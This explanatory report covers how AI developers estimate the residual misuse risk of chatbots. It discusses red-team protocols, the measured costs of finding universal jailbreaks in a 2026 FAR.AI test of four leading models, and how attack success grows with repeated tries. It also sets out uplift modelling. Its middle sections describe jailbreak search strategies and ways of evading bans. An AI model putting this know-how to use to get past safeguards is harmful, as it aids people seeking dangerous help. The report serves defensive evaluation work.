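In *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, a controlled study in Jersey City, Weisburd and colleagues (2006) tested whether intensive policing of a drug market and an area of street prostitution displaced crime to nearby blocks that were not policed intensively. They used interviews with offenders and more than 6,000 twenty-minute observations. Crime in the nearby blocks fell. Some offenders said they were unwilling to leave familiar streets, and dealers feared others who already worked elsewhere.

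When West German police began fining motorcyclists without helmets on the spot in 1980, thieves did not simply switch to other vehicles. A person who steals a motorcycle on impulse seldom has a helmet, so the fines made such thefts riskier. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) reports that motorcycle thefts fell from about 153,000 in 1980 to 54,000 in 1986. Car thefts rose from about 64,000 to 70,000, and bicycle thefts were lower in 1986 than in 1980. Even if displacement caused the whole rise in car thefts, it offset only about 6% of the fall in motorcycle thefts. The comparison has no control group, so other changes may have affected all three figures.

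Protecting only some targets worked less well. Britain required steering locks on new cars from 1971, and thieves turned to older ones. *Crime as Opportunity* (Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, 1976) reported that new cars fell from about 21% of cars stolen in London in 1969 to 5% in 1973. West Germany had required locks on all cars, old and new, and thefts there fell sharply.

These studies are good evidence against assuming that every refused attacker will carry on elsewhere. But displacement is probably more common between chatbots than in these studies, since opening another website takes a minute and involves no rival dealers. The steering locks are the closest parallel, because an attacker can easily pass over a protected system for an unprotected one. They also suggest that a safeguard prevents more harm when every developer adopts it. However, the supply of unprotected cars shrinks as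 old ones are scrapped, while published model weights remain available.

Partial displacement can reduce a safeguard's benefit without eliminating it. If a safeguard stops 100 attackers and 60 of them switch to a method that does half as much harm on average, it prevents 70% of the harm they would have done. If all 100 switch to an equally harmful method, it prevents none. Without data on switching, the analyst should calculate both cases and an intermediate one.

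### Added harm or total harm

Fallbacks also raise the question of whether a developer should answer for all the harm people do with its system, or only for the harm the system adds, which is its uplift.

The argument for counting only added harm is that a decision should depend on what it changes. If an equally capable open model is already available, withholding another one may protect nobody and will still deprive people of its benefits. The benefits Tse and colleagues list for open-weight models are independent safety research, use where internet access is poor, and security work that defenders can do on their own machines. Total harm includes losses that the developer cannot prevent. In the earlier fraud example, the 45 fraudsters who get the safeguarded chatbot's help take an average of $675,000 a year between them. Without the chatbot, they would still take $270,000 using the weaker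 model, but a total-harm standard would count the whole $675,000 against the developer.

OpenAI gave added harm more weight when it assessed the first open-weight models in its gpt-oss series. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that a developer can do little after such a release. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other companies' open models and with a version of its closed o3 model that did not refuse requests, which represented the most an attacker could get out of o3. An attacker who must first get past o3's safeguards will usually get less, so comparing gpt-oss with this version may understate the added harm.

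But if a standard is based only on added harm, every company can meet it even when their products together add harm. Suppose two companies offer equally capable chatbots with no safeguards. Of the 100 frauds attempted each year, 30% succeed with either chatbot and 12% succeed with neither. If one company withdraws its chatbot, the fraudsters use the other and the annual loss stays at $1.5 million. Neither company adds any harm by this standard, although the two chatbots together add $900,000 a year in losses.

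The same thing can happen over time. If nine models in a row each raise the chance of a successful fraud by two percentage points, each adds $100,000 of harm a year compared with the one before. All nine would pass a limit of $150,000 on added harm, and the total would again be $900,000. Fixing the comparison world at a chosen date prevents this, but the figure then no longer shows what the developer's latest decision changed.

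Counting total harm keeps every company responsible for the misuse of its own product, whatever its competitors do. It gives each company a reason to add safeguards even if no competitor has done so yet. It also doesn't depend on the developer's choice of comparison world, a choice that nearly doubled the estimated uplift in the fraud example. And a fallback that excuses a company today may disappear if a competitor improves its safeguards.

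The Shapley value, a method from game theory, is one way to divide the responsibility. It averages what each company adds over every order in which the companies could have arrived. Whichever of the two chatbots comes first adds $900,000 and the other adds nothing, so each company would answer for $450,000. Timm and colleagues propose a common minimum standard of safeguards that every leading developer should meet, whatever the others do. In CTC Sentinel, Hadley wants duties for the companies that store, distribute and run open models as well. These companies can check customers who run altered models at scale, which the original developer cannot do.

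A developer deciding on a release should use added harm, but calculate it twice. The first calculation takes other companies' systems as they are, and the second assumes that those companies protect theirs as well as the best in the industry. In the two-chatbot example, each company's first result is zero, and its second is $900,000 if the best safeguards stop every fraudster. A large gap between the results means that the developer can claim to add little harm only because other companies are negligent. The developer should report the residual risk alongside both figures.

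If the alternative is an equally capable open model, even the second calculation may give a figure near zero, because nobody can add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded. The decision to publish that model's weights then deserves closer scrutiny than later closed releases. Tse and colleagues similarly argue that developers should act on lower levels of dangerous capability before an open release than before a closed one.

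## Measure the cost and success of attacks on the safeguards

The examples so far used invented costs and chances of success. To get real ones, a developer has to pay people to attack the system and record how long each success takes.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Clymer and colleagues propose gathering the evidence with a procedure that estimates how many hours an attack takes. An estimate that is too high will lead the developer to underestimate the risk, and one that is too low will have the opposite effect.

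### Choose the requests

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers every stage of the attacker's project. Each stage's share of the set should match its share of the requests a real attacker would make.

The measured cost will be too high if the people who build the safeguards have seen the test requests, because they can train the system to refuse those requests specifically. Clymer and colleagues therefore hide the requests and the process for generating them from the safeguards team. Harmless substitutes for dangerous questions can make the measured cost too high or too low, so a developer that uses them has to show that its safeguards refuse them as thoroughly as the originals.

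Some harms can be caused in too many ways to list. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work, reasoning that someone who can't get help with these won't get help with the rest. This underestimates the cost of getting help with a typical request, which is safer than overestimating it.

The order of the requests matters too. Clymer and colleagues let testers start with the requests they find easiest, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular stages. Suppose a project has three stages with ten requests each, and a tester fulfils ten, nine and two of them. A simple count gives 21. A stricter score counts only as many requests in each stage as the tester fulfilled in the weakest one, which gives two per stage and six in total. The stricter score is much more accurate for an attacker who cannot skip a stage.

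### Recruit and pay the red team

Clymer and colleagues combine two groups of testers. Contractors, hired for their skill at evading safeguards, get a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the estimated risk. Members of the public join through a bug bounty programme and earn money only for the requests they fulfil. Nobody on the red team should own shares in the developer, since a successful attack could delay a release. The testers also need everything a real attacker would have, including other AI models, a cash budget and attacks for sale on black markets, and they need to know at least as much about the safeguards as an attacker would.

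The measured cost of an attack will be too high if the testers are bored or have a conflict of interest, and too low if they are more skilled than real attackers. Clymer and colleagues accept a cost that is too low because they want an upper limit on the risk from novices. A developer who wants a central estimate could also pay some novices to attempt the attacks, and measure how much slower they are than the skilled testers.

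One proposal for keeping contractors motivated is to remove those who do much worse than the rest, but this can distort the results. If five contractors need 20, 30, 40, 100 and 200 hours for their first success, the average is 78 hours. Without the slowest two, it is 30 hours. The developer can remove people from the team but should keep their results in the data.

Even an excellent red team is much smaller than the public. Suppose each person has one chance in a thousand of finding a universal jailbreak. A team of 20 has a 2% chance of finding one before release, while 5,000 users have a 99% chance of finding one afterwards. Clymer and colleagues therefore continue the evaluation after release and let testers search for months.

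### Record the evasion cost curves

An evasion cost curve shows how many requests a tester has got the system to fulfil after a given time spent getting past the safeguards. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the system would give without safeguards. The tester moves on to the next request once the score is high enough.

Here are invented results for three testers with the same 30 requests:

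| Hours spent | Tester 1 | Tester 2 | Tester 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 70 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 100 | 12 | 5 | 30 |

Tester 3 found a universal jailbreak after 80 hours. At 100 hours, the three testers average about 16 requests, which is not representative of any of them. Clymer and colleagues preserve the differences between testers by estimating a distribution of times for each number of requests.

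Tester 1 took 100 hours to fulfil 12 requests and Tester 3 took a little over 80 hours, but Tester 2 had still not finished after 100 hours. Leaving Tester 2 out, or recording their time as 100 hours, would make attacks look quicker than they are. The correct entry is "more than 100 hours", which standard statistical methods for survival times can handle.

The results from Tester 3's last few hours may overstate the risk. A real attacker can use only a few answers a day, because each one leads to work away from the AI system, and the developer may repair the weakness in the meantime. To imitate this, Clymer and colleagues have the developer repair known weaknesses after every three fulfilled requests as well as every 24 hours. They assume that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day.

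### Measure the cost of bans separately

If the developer banned testers as it bans users, testers would spend much of their time opening new accounts instead of searching, and the results would vary more from tester to tester. The method described earlier therefore adds hours to a tester's total for each ban they would have received. The separate team has to measure those hours only once for a given set of identity checks.

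An average replacement time can mislead when each new account is harder to get than the last. Suppose the separate team needs 2 hours for its first replacement account, 10 for the second and 40 for the third, an average of about 17. If a tester searches for 40 hours and is banned three times, her total is 92 hours whether the developer adds the average three times or the three actual figures. But if she is banned only once, using the average gives a total of 57 hours instead of 42.

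The measured cost will be too high if the experts who adjust it for illegal methods, such as using stolen identities, underestimate how quick these methods are. It will also be too high if testers are careless because they lose nothing when they are banned, so the developer must reduce their pay for each ban. However, an estimate based only on hours does not account for attackers who quit after a ban because they fear being reported to the police, so it overstates the risk from them.

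### Combine and extrapolate

The developer then has to merge the results into what AISI describes as a combined picture of how much the safeguards slow attackers down. It should add each tester's ban hours to that tester's curve, at the points where the bans would have happened. Adding average ban hours to an average curve would hide any link between the two. There may well be a link, because a tester who makes more tries an hour also gives the developer more activity to notice.

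The curves end where testing ended, but some attackers will continue for much longer. Tester 2 fulfilled five requests in 100 hours. At the same pace, she would fulfil all 30 in 600 hours. If she began with the easiest requests, she might fulfil only eight or nine in that time. If she found a universal jailbreak at hour 150, she could fulfil the rest within days. Her first 100 hours are consistent with all three projections, so choosing between them requires judgement, and that choice can affect the estimated risk more than the test results do.

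Clymer and colleagues advise developers to evaluate continuously, for example through a bug bounty programme, so that new results replace the extrapolation. A developer who tests only occasionally should assume that attackers progress faster than the testers' curves suggest.

### Four leading models in July 2026

Automated tests are a cheaper way to compare systems. Timm and colleagues ran one for the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, on four companies' flagship models. The dollar costs of universal jailbreaks quoted earlier come from that test.

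The first 1,000 candidate attacks were random combinations of 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. An experienced red-teamer then assembled 500 more from the same blocks. Each candidate was a reusable method that could be applied to any request. The test set had 360 requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

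Trying every candidate on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues used three rounds. A candidate had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. It counted as universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. With only eight requests, the first round passes 97% of candidates that work 75% of the time, but only about 0.5% of those that work 10% of the time.

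| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided candidates | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | None found | None found |

Attacks succeeded far more often when an expert red-teamer guided them. Against Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random candidates were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. A random search therefore needs about 16 candidates on average to break Grok 4.5 and 56 to break Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the expert would need one or two for either. An attacker who can hire such an expert would pay mainly for the expert's time, which the dollar figures don't include.

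Random search is still useful for finding weak spots. Across the two susceptible models and the five domains, random and expert-guided success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, so random candidates mostly did best where the expert's did. A developer could use a cheap random search to decide where to send its human testers.

Grading errors probably make the cost estimates too high. In a check of 600 responses, the automated grader wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 24% of the successes that human reviewers identified, so some candidates with true success rates above 75% may have been scored below it. Chance can also make the estimates too low, because a candidate with a true success rate of 70% has about a one in five chance of reaching 75% on 72 requests.

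### What the dollar figures mean

The simple average cost of a universal jailbreak is the money spent testing a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Testing found 63 for Grok 4.5 at an average of $58 each, which implies a total of about $3,700. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, testing cost about $5,000 and found 18, an average of about $280 each. With so few successes, chance alone could have put the Gemini average anywhere from about $180 to $440.

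An average is not a price at which success is certain. If each candidate has the same independent chance of working, an attacker who spends B dollars when the average cost is A has a chance of about

1 − e^(−B/A)

With $100, he would have an 82% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and a 30% chance for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Timm and colleagues also calculate a modelled cost, which should not be confused with the simple average. The modelled attacker needs only one universal jailbreak in one domain and wants to be confident that it is reliable. He takes the candidates in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If fewer than half of these tries work, he drops the candidate. Otherwise he extends the test to 103 requests, and he stops searching at the first candidate that succeeds on at least 75% of them. His expected cost is

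c × [K₁ + s × (K₂ − K₁)] × (n / W) × D

Here, c is the average price of a try, K₁ is 8, K₂ is 103, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the short test, and n is the number of candidates. The expression in square brackets is therefore the average number of tries per candidate.

W is the number of candidates expected to pass both tests, so n / W is the number he has to work through on average. For a candidate v with a measured success rate pᵥ,

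- sᵥ = P(Bin(K₁, pᵥ) ≥ 0.5 K₁) is its chance of passing the short test
- qᵥ = P(Bin(K₂, g(pᵥ)) ≥ 0.75 K₂) is its chance of passing the long one
- wᵥ = sᵥ × qᵥ, and W is the sum of wᵥ over all candidates

Bin(K, p) is the number of successes in K independent attempts, each of which succeeds with probability p. The function g penalizes unreliable candidates. It is 0 for success rates up to 50%, jumps to 0.3 just above 50%, rises linearly to 1 at 90%, and stays at 1 for higher rates.

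Finally, D corrects for candidates that are nearly the same:

D = Σᵤ Σᵥ wᵤ wᵥ ρᵤᵥ / Σᵥ wᵥ²

where ρᵤᵥ measures how far two candidates share building blocks, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, ignoring blocks that every candidate contains. If the successful candidates have nothing in common, D is 1. Twenty identical ones would make D equal to 20, so they would count as a single success.

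Suppose a try costs 5 cents, 5% of 1,000 candidates pass the short test, W is 20 and D is 1.5. The attacker makes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 tries per candidate and works through 50 candidates. The expected cost is $0.05 × 12.75 × 50 × 1.5, or about $48. Without the short test, the attacker would make 103 tries per candidate and spend about $390.

The modelled costs for each domain are higher than the simple averages:

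| Modelled cost by domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If the attacker skips the short test, the range rises to $719–$954 for Grok 4.5 and to $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking is more trustworthy than the prices, because Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break and Gemini 3.1 Pro the next cheapest under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

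Two details of the formula are questionable. Timm and colleagues chose 103 requests so that a candidate with a true success rate of 75% would have only a 5% chance of being accepted. That requires a pass mark of about 85 successes, but the formula uses 78, which such a candidate reaches nearly half the time. The correction D is also hard to justify for an attacker who draws at random from the same collection, because he finds a success just as quickly whether or not the successes resemble each other. It makes more sense as an allowance for repairs, since one repair could block many similar candidates.

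Both costs assume that the attacker already has the FAR.AI toolkit. Someone who has to build an equivalent, or find enough working methods to fill it, will pay more. The prices cover only the charges for using the model, not the attacker's time or lost accounts. Each candidate takes 40 requests in the first round, so finding one universal jailbreak takes more than 600 harmful requests on average for Grok 4.5 and more than 2,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer that bans accounts quickly could make the search far more expensive than the quoted prices.

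Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, which change in response to the system's answers, because they cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended systems, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't cover the attacks a serious attacker would be most likely to use against them.

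### What zero successes prove

Suppose a tester draws n independent attacks from some population and all of them fail. If a share r of that population works, the chance of this result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The largest r that still gives the result at least a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

and the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/n.

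For the 1,000 random candidates that failed against Claude Fable 5, the limit is 0.3%. The building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 could still work, but an attacker would need to test over 300 candidates on average to find one.

The 500 expert-guided failures give an upper limit of 0.6% on the success rate, but for a different population, the candidates that this red-teamer would build from this collection. They are more informative about skilled attackers. If the red-teamer had multiplied the success rate by 26, as happened with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a success rate of 0.3% for random candidates would have meant about 38 successes in the 500 expert-guided attempts.

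Neither limit covers untested kinds of attack. All 1,500 candidates came from 23 core strategies, so the sample size for judging new strategies is at most 23. Those 23 were not a random sample of all possible strategies, because developers can study and block published methods, and one good filter may have stopped many of the 23. Even if the sample had been random, 23 failures would only show that no more than about 12% of strategies work.

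Timm and colleagues turn the zero into a minimum cost by setting W to 3 in their formula, which gives $14,200. They interpret this as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95% confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists. But the formula gives an average cost, so if the success rate equalled the limit, an attacker with a tenth of that money would still have a nearly 10% chance of success. They also report the same figure for every model and domain without a success, although the formula depends on each model's price per try, so it is at best a rough common minimum. The more than hundredfold difference in cost mentioned earlier depends on this minimum. The simple averages for the two models they broke differ by a factor of about five.

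A system without a known universal jailbreak may still give some prohibited answers. Timm and colleagues also sent the models each of the 360 requests ten times without an attack. Grok 4.5 gave a prohibited answer at least once to 15 of the requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

### How success grows with tries and computing power

According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), sophisticated attackers given ten tries can bypass safeguards about half the time. The figure comes from AI developers' own reports on models released between April 2024 and July 2025, and the success rate fell slightly over that period. The attacks were prompt injections, in which attackers craft inputs to make a system break its rules. Those inputs often come from a third party, so the figure is only indirect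 evidence about users who want prohibited help for themselves.

The success rate within ten tries is not enough to predict the rate within fifty. If every try has the same independent chance of success, a 50% success rate within ten tries implies 6.7% per try and 97% within fifty. But if attacks almost always succeed within ten tries on half the targets and never succeed on the other half, the success rate within fifty tries is still about 50%. Evaluators should therefore report success rates for several numbers of tries.

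They can estimate these points from one set of runs. If a tester runs the same attack n times and succeeds c times, the estimated chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 3 successes in 12 runs, the estimate for five tries is 84%. Putting the observed rate of 25% straight into the formula for independent tries gives 76%, which is too low on average.

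Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* to study attackers with a fixed computing budget. They started with an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps) built on an open-weight Qwen model. The attacker could improve the agent with eight hours of computing time on an H100 (a high-end AI chip), at a cost of less than $36, but could not use a stronger model or any outside knowledge.

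The agent attempted 36 hacking exercises from a competition for high-school students. It initially solved 58% of them on a single try. The best way of improving it within the budget raised this rate to over 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%, or about eight more exercises.

Wei and colleagues compared five ways to spend the budget. The attacker could repeat the task, allow more steps per try, let the agent revise its instructions after a failure, train the model on its own successes, or have it redesign its way of working. Revising the instructions worked best, so a test that only repeats the same attack will underestimate an attacker who learns from failure.

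Extra tries helped less and less. Wei and colleagues note that a curve of the form

R(k) = exp(−a × k^(−b))

often fits the average success rate R after k tries, with a and b positive. If the rate starts at 58% and b is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the second try adds 10 percentage points and the tenth adds less than one, for a total of 84%. Treating all the exercises as equally hard and the tries as independent would give over 99.9%. The hard exercises account for the difference, because they remain unsolved after many tries.

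These gains depend on the attacker being able to start again. If the target locks him out or remembers his earlier moves, he may get only one try and must make his improvements beforehand, which takes more computing power. Wei and colleagues therefore want the two situations assessed separately. A chatbot falls in between, since a user can open a new conversation but may lose the account.

The study measured hacking skill and did not test safeguards, so its 40% figure is not an estimate of how much easier safeguards become to evade. The exercises also confirmed each correct answer immediately, which a chatbot does not do for a novice. As Wei notes in *The “Bubble” of Risk*, computing power is a convenient but imperfect measure of what attackers can do.

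Evaluators should keep increasing the budget until success levels off. Among the earlier evaluations that Wei and colleagues reviewed, those with repeated tries allowed 3 to 30, and the lower limits may end testing while success is still rising steeply.

### Are the answers as good after a jailbreak?

Getting past the safeguards may make a model's answers worse, which would help the defender. Timm and colleagues summarise two studies of this effect. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues showed that jailbreaks can reduce a model's abilities. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu and colleagues found that this loss disappears as models become more capable. The results are compatible if the loss was mainly a weakness of less capable models.

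Whether a jailbreak makes a model less accurate matters most for long projects. Suppose a model without safeguards gives correct answers 80% of the time and a jailbreak lowers this to 60%. For a project that needs ten correct answers in a row, the chance of getting all ten falls from 11% to 0.6%. A developer that wrongly assumed this loss of accuracy would underestimate that chance by a factor of almost 18.

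Timm and colleagues graded answers on whether they were relevant, complied in detail, and included at least half of a list of harmful details compiled from another jailbroken model's answers. They did not check whether the answers were correct. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak more strictly, as one that produces the same answers as unrestricted access. Some of the attacks that FAR.AI counted as universal might not meet that definition.

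A developer can measure how much a jailbreak reduces the quality of a model's answers by asking the model the same difficult but harmless questions with and without the jailbreak, and comparing the share it answers correctly. Until someone has done this for a leading model, it is sensible to assume that the jailbreak does not reduce the quality of its answers.

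## Calculate residual risk from time and effort

A red team tells the developer how many hours an attack takes, but to decide whether to release a system, the developer needs to know how much harm to expect. Clymer and colleagues connect the two in what they call an uplift model. Its central idea is that safeguards use up the attacker's time. An attacker who has 90 days for a project and loses 60 to refusals and bans gets only as far as they would have in 30 days without safeguards.

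Security researchers have measured protection in units of time before. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey, describes a method by Leversage and Byres based on the burglary ratings of safes, which measure how long a burglar needs to break in. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* describes the "compromise graphs" that McQueen and colleagues introduced in 2006, which estimate how long each phase of a network attack takes. The estimates depend partly on the attacker's skill. The uplift model also estimates how many attackers have that much time and what they could achieve with it.

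### The inputs and the basic equation

The model needs seven inputs:

| Symbol | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| a | Misuse attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| D | Average damage when an attempt succeeds | Experts on the threat |
| f(t) | Willingness-to-pay distribution: how the time that attackers invest varies | Experts on the threat |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after t days with no AI system | Experts on the threat |
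| p_pre(t) | The same chance with the unsafeguarded AI system | The same experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Prohibited requests an attacker makes per day with the unsafeguarded system | The same experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Total time needed to get past the safeguards for r requests | The red team |

The two functions p_none and p_pre are time-cost curves, which show how the chance of success rises with the time invested. An attacker who invests t days succeeds with probability p(t). Averaging over all attackers, each weighted by how common their time investment is, gives the chance that a typical attempt succeeds. Multiplying by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the expected yearly harm:

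R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

This is the formula N × p × D from the beginning, with p calculated from the attackers' time. If the attackers fall into a few groups, the integral is a weighted average.

The analyst uses the equation three times, with a different curve each time. The curve p_none gives the risk without the AI system, p_pre gives the risk with the unsafeguarded system, and a third curve, p_post, gives the residual risk. The uplift of the safeguarded system is

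U = R_post − R_none

The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre instead of p_none. This is apparently a misprint, since the paper defines p_none as the curve for a world without the AI system but never uses it in a formula. As printed, the formula would lead to subtracting the risk of the unsafeguarded system, so any safeguard that worked at all would produce negative uplift.

The damage D can be very large. Righetti equates a rise in the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.1% to 0.6% with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies around two million deaths per epidemic. An error in D changes the residual risk and the uplift by the same factor, so it does not affect which of two safeguards looks better, but it can easily change whether either is good enough.

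Past experience can limit some of the inputs. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) say in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is too little data to validate most models of AI risk, but that the recent absence of biological attacks puts an upper bound on that risk. If a kind of attack has not succeeded in 30 years, for example, the rate without AI is probably no higher than about 3/30, or 0.1 successes a year. Experts whose values for a and p_none imply a much higher rate should revise them.

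### How evasion time shifts the curve

Experts cannot easily estimate p_post directly because it depends on how well the safeguards work. Clymer and colleagues instead derive it from p_pre, using the number of fulfilled requests to measure the attacker's progress.

With the unsafeguarded system, an attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. At that point his chance of success is p_pre(r/Q). With safeguards, he makes the same r requests and ends up equally far along, but he has also spent E(r) days getting past the safeguards. Therefore

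p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker makes three requests a day when there are no safeguards, and needs an extra two thirds of a day to get each request past the safeguards when there are. With safeguards, 90 requests take him 90 days, 30 on useful work and 60 on evasion. His chance of success after those 90 days is the same as after 30 days with the unsafeguarded system.

To find the chance for someone with t days in total, the analyst looks for the number of useful days, u, that satisfies

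u + E(Q × u) = t

and then reads p_pre(u) from the curve.

The shape of E(r) matters as well as its size. Suppose another set of safeguards takes 60 days to break with a universal jailbreak, after which every request goes through. An attacker with 90 days gets 30 useful days under either set. But an attacker with 270 days gets 210 useful days under this set, compared with 90 under the first, where every request takes two thirds of a day. A developer who tested only 90-day projects would think the two sets were equally good.

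### A worked example

Suppose there are 20 misuse attempts a year. Attackers spend two days evading the safeguards for each day of useful work, so only a third of their time is useful. For short projects, suppose the unsafeguarded curve gives a 0.2% chance of success after 10 days.

| Days invested | Share of attempts | Chance with no AI | Chance with unsafeguarded AI | Useful days with safeguards | Chance with safeguarded AI |
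|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.2% |
| 90 | 30% | 0.4% | 5% | 30 | 1% |
| 270 | 10% | 2% | 15% | 90 | 5% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.076** | **0.72** | | **0.184** |

The last figure comes from

20 × (0.6 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.184

Without safeguards, the uplift is 0.72 − 0.076, or 0.644 successes a year. With them, it is 0.184 − 0.076, or 0.108. Multiplying by D would convert these figures to damage.

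The safeguards remove 83% of the uplift and 74% of the total risk. Attackers are still expected to succeed about once every five years, compared with once every thirteen years if the AI system did not exist. The 270-day attackers make a tenth of the attempts but account for 54% of the residual risk.

### When the formula gives negative uplift

Now suppose that the safeguards add 26 days of evasion to each useful day. An attacker with 270 days gets 10 useful days and, according to the formula, a 0.2% chance of success. Without any AI, he would have a 2% chance. The formula assumes that he keeps using the chatbot for all 270 days, even though he would be ten times more likely to succeed without it.

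If both curves start from zero and are straight between the known points, the 30-day and 90-day attackers have chances of about 0.02% and 0.07%, and the expected number of successes is 0.011 a year. Subtracting the 0.076 expected without AI gives an uplift of −0.065, which on paper means that releasing the chatbot has reduced the risk.

The repair is to let each attacker take the better route:

p_repaired(t) = the larger of p_post(t) and p_none(t)

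All three groups now work without AI, so the residual risk is 0.076 and the uplift is zero. The repair does not change the result of the original example, because the chatbot is still the better route for everyone at two days of evasion per useful day. With these curves, the two routes are equally good at five days of evasion per useful day, and strengthening the safeguards beyond that point would not reduce the risk further.

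In the repaired formula, the attacker still has to choose one route for the whole project. At 26 days of evasion per useful day and three requests a day, one answer takes him nearly nine days. If a particular answer would save him 60 days of reading, he should get that answer from the chatbot and do everything else without it. He saves a net 51 days or so, so the true uplift is positive although the formula gives zero.

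The repair also assumes that he knows from the start which route is better. An attacker who spends 60 days on the chatbot before giving up has only 210 days left, and his chance of succeeding without AI falls from 2% to about 1.5%. Uplift can therefore be negative in reality, because a well-protected chatbot can waste an attacker's time. But a developer should not count on this benefit, because it disappears once attackers hear that the chatbot is not worth trying.

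The fallback may be another AI system. If a free open-weight model gives the three groups chances of success of 0.15%, 0.7% and 3%, the expected number of successes cannot fall below 0.12 a year, however strong the chatbot's safeguards are. The analyst should therefore replace p_none in the repair with the curve for the best available fallback.

### When evasion time varies between attackers

Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as random because some people find a way past the safeguards much sooner than others, but their equation does not include a rule for averaging over the possible values. Simply putting the average evasion time into the equation can badly underestimate the risk.

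Suppose that half the attackers know a working universal jailbreak and lose no time to evasion, while the other half need four days of evasion for each useful day. The average is still two days, as in the original example. But the first half are as likely to succeed as they would be without safeguards, and they alone produce 0.36 expected successes a year. The other half add about 0.05, so the residual risk is 0.41, more than twice the 0.184 calculated from the average evasion time.

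The analyst should instead simulate many attackers, sample an evasion cost curve for each one, calculate each attacker's chance of success, and only then average the chances. In the red-team example, this keeps the tester who found a universal jailbreak after 80 hours separate from the two who did not.

### What trials show about the time-cost curves

The closest thing to a published measurement of these curves is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use leading AI models from mid-2025 with the safety filters turned off.

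Within 156 hours, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks. These figures give one point on each curve, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance. On one task, growing cells, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

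In the worked example, unsafeguarded AI makes success 7.5 to 12.5 times as likely, far more than this trial supports for laboratory work with the models of 2025. But the trial does not justify setting p_pre equal to p_none. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, rather than treat the result as proof of safety. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and today's models are more capable.

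The trial also gives reason to doubt expert judgement, which supplies most of the model's inputs. In a companion survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. These predictions were nearly twice the actual rate for the internet group and about five times the rate for the AI group. A risk model built on them would have shown a large uplift that the trial did not find.

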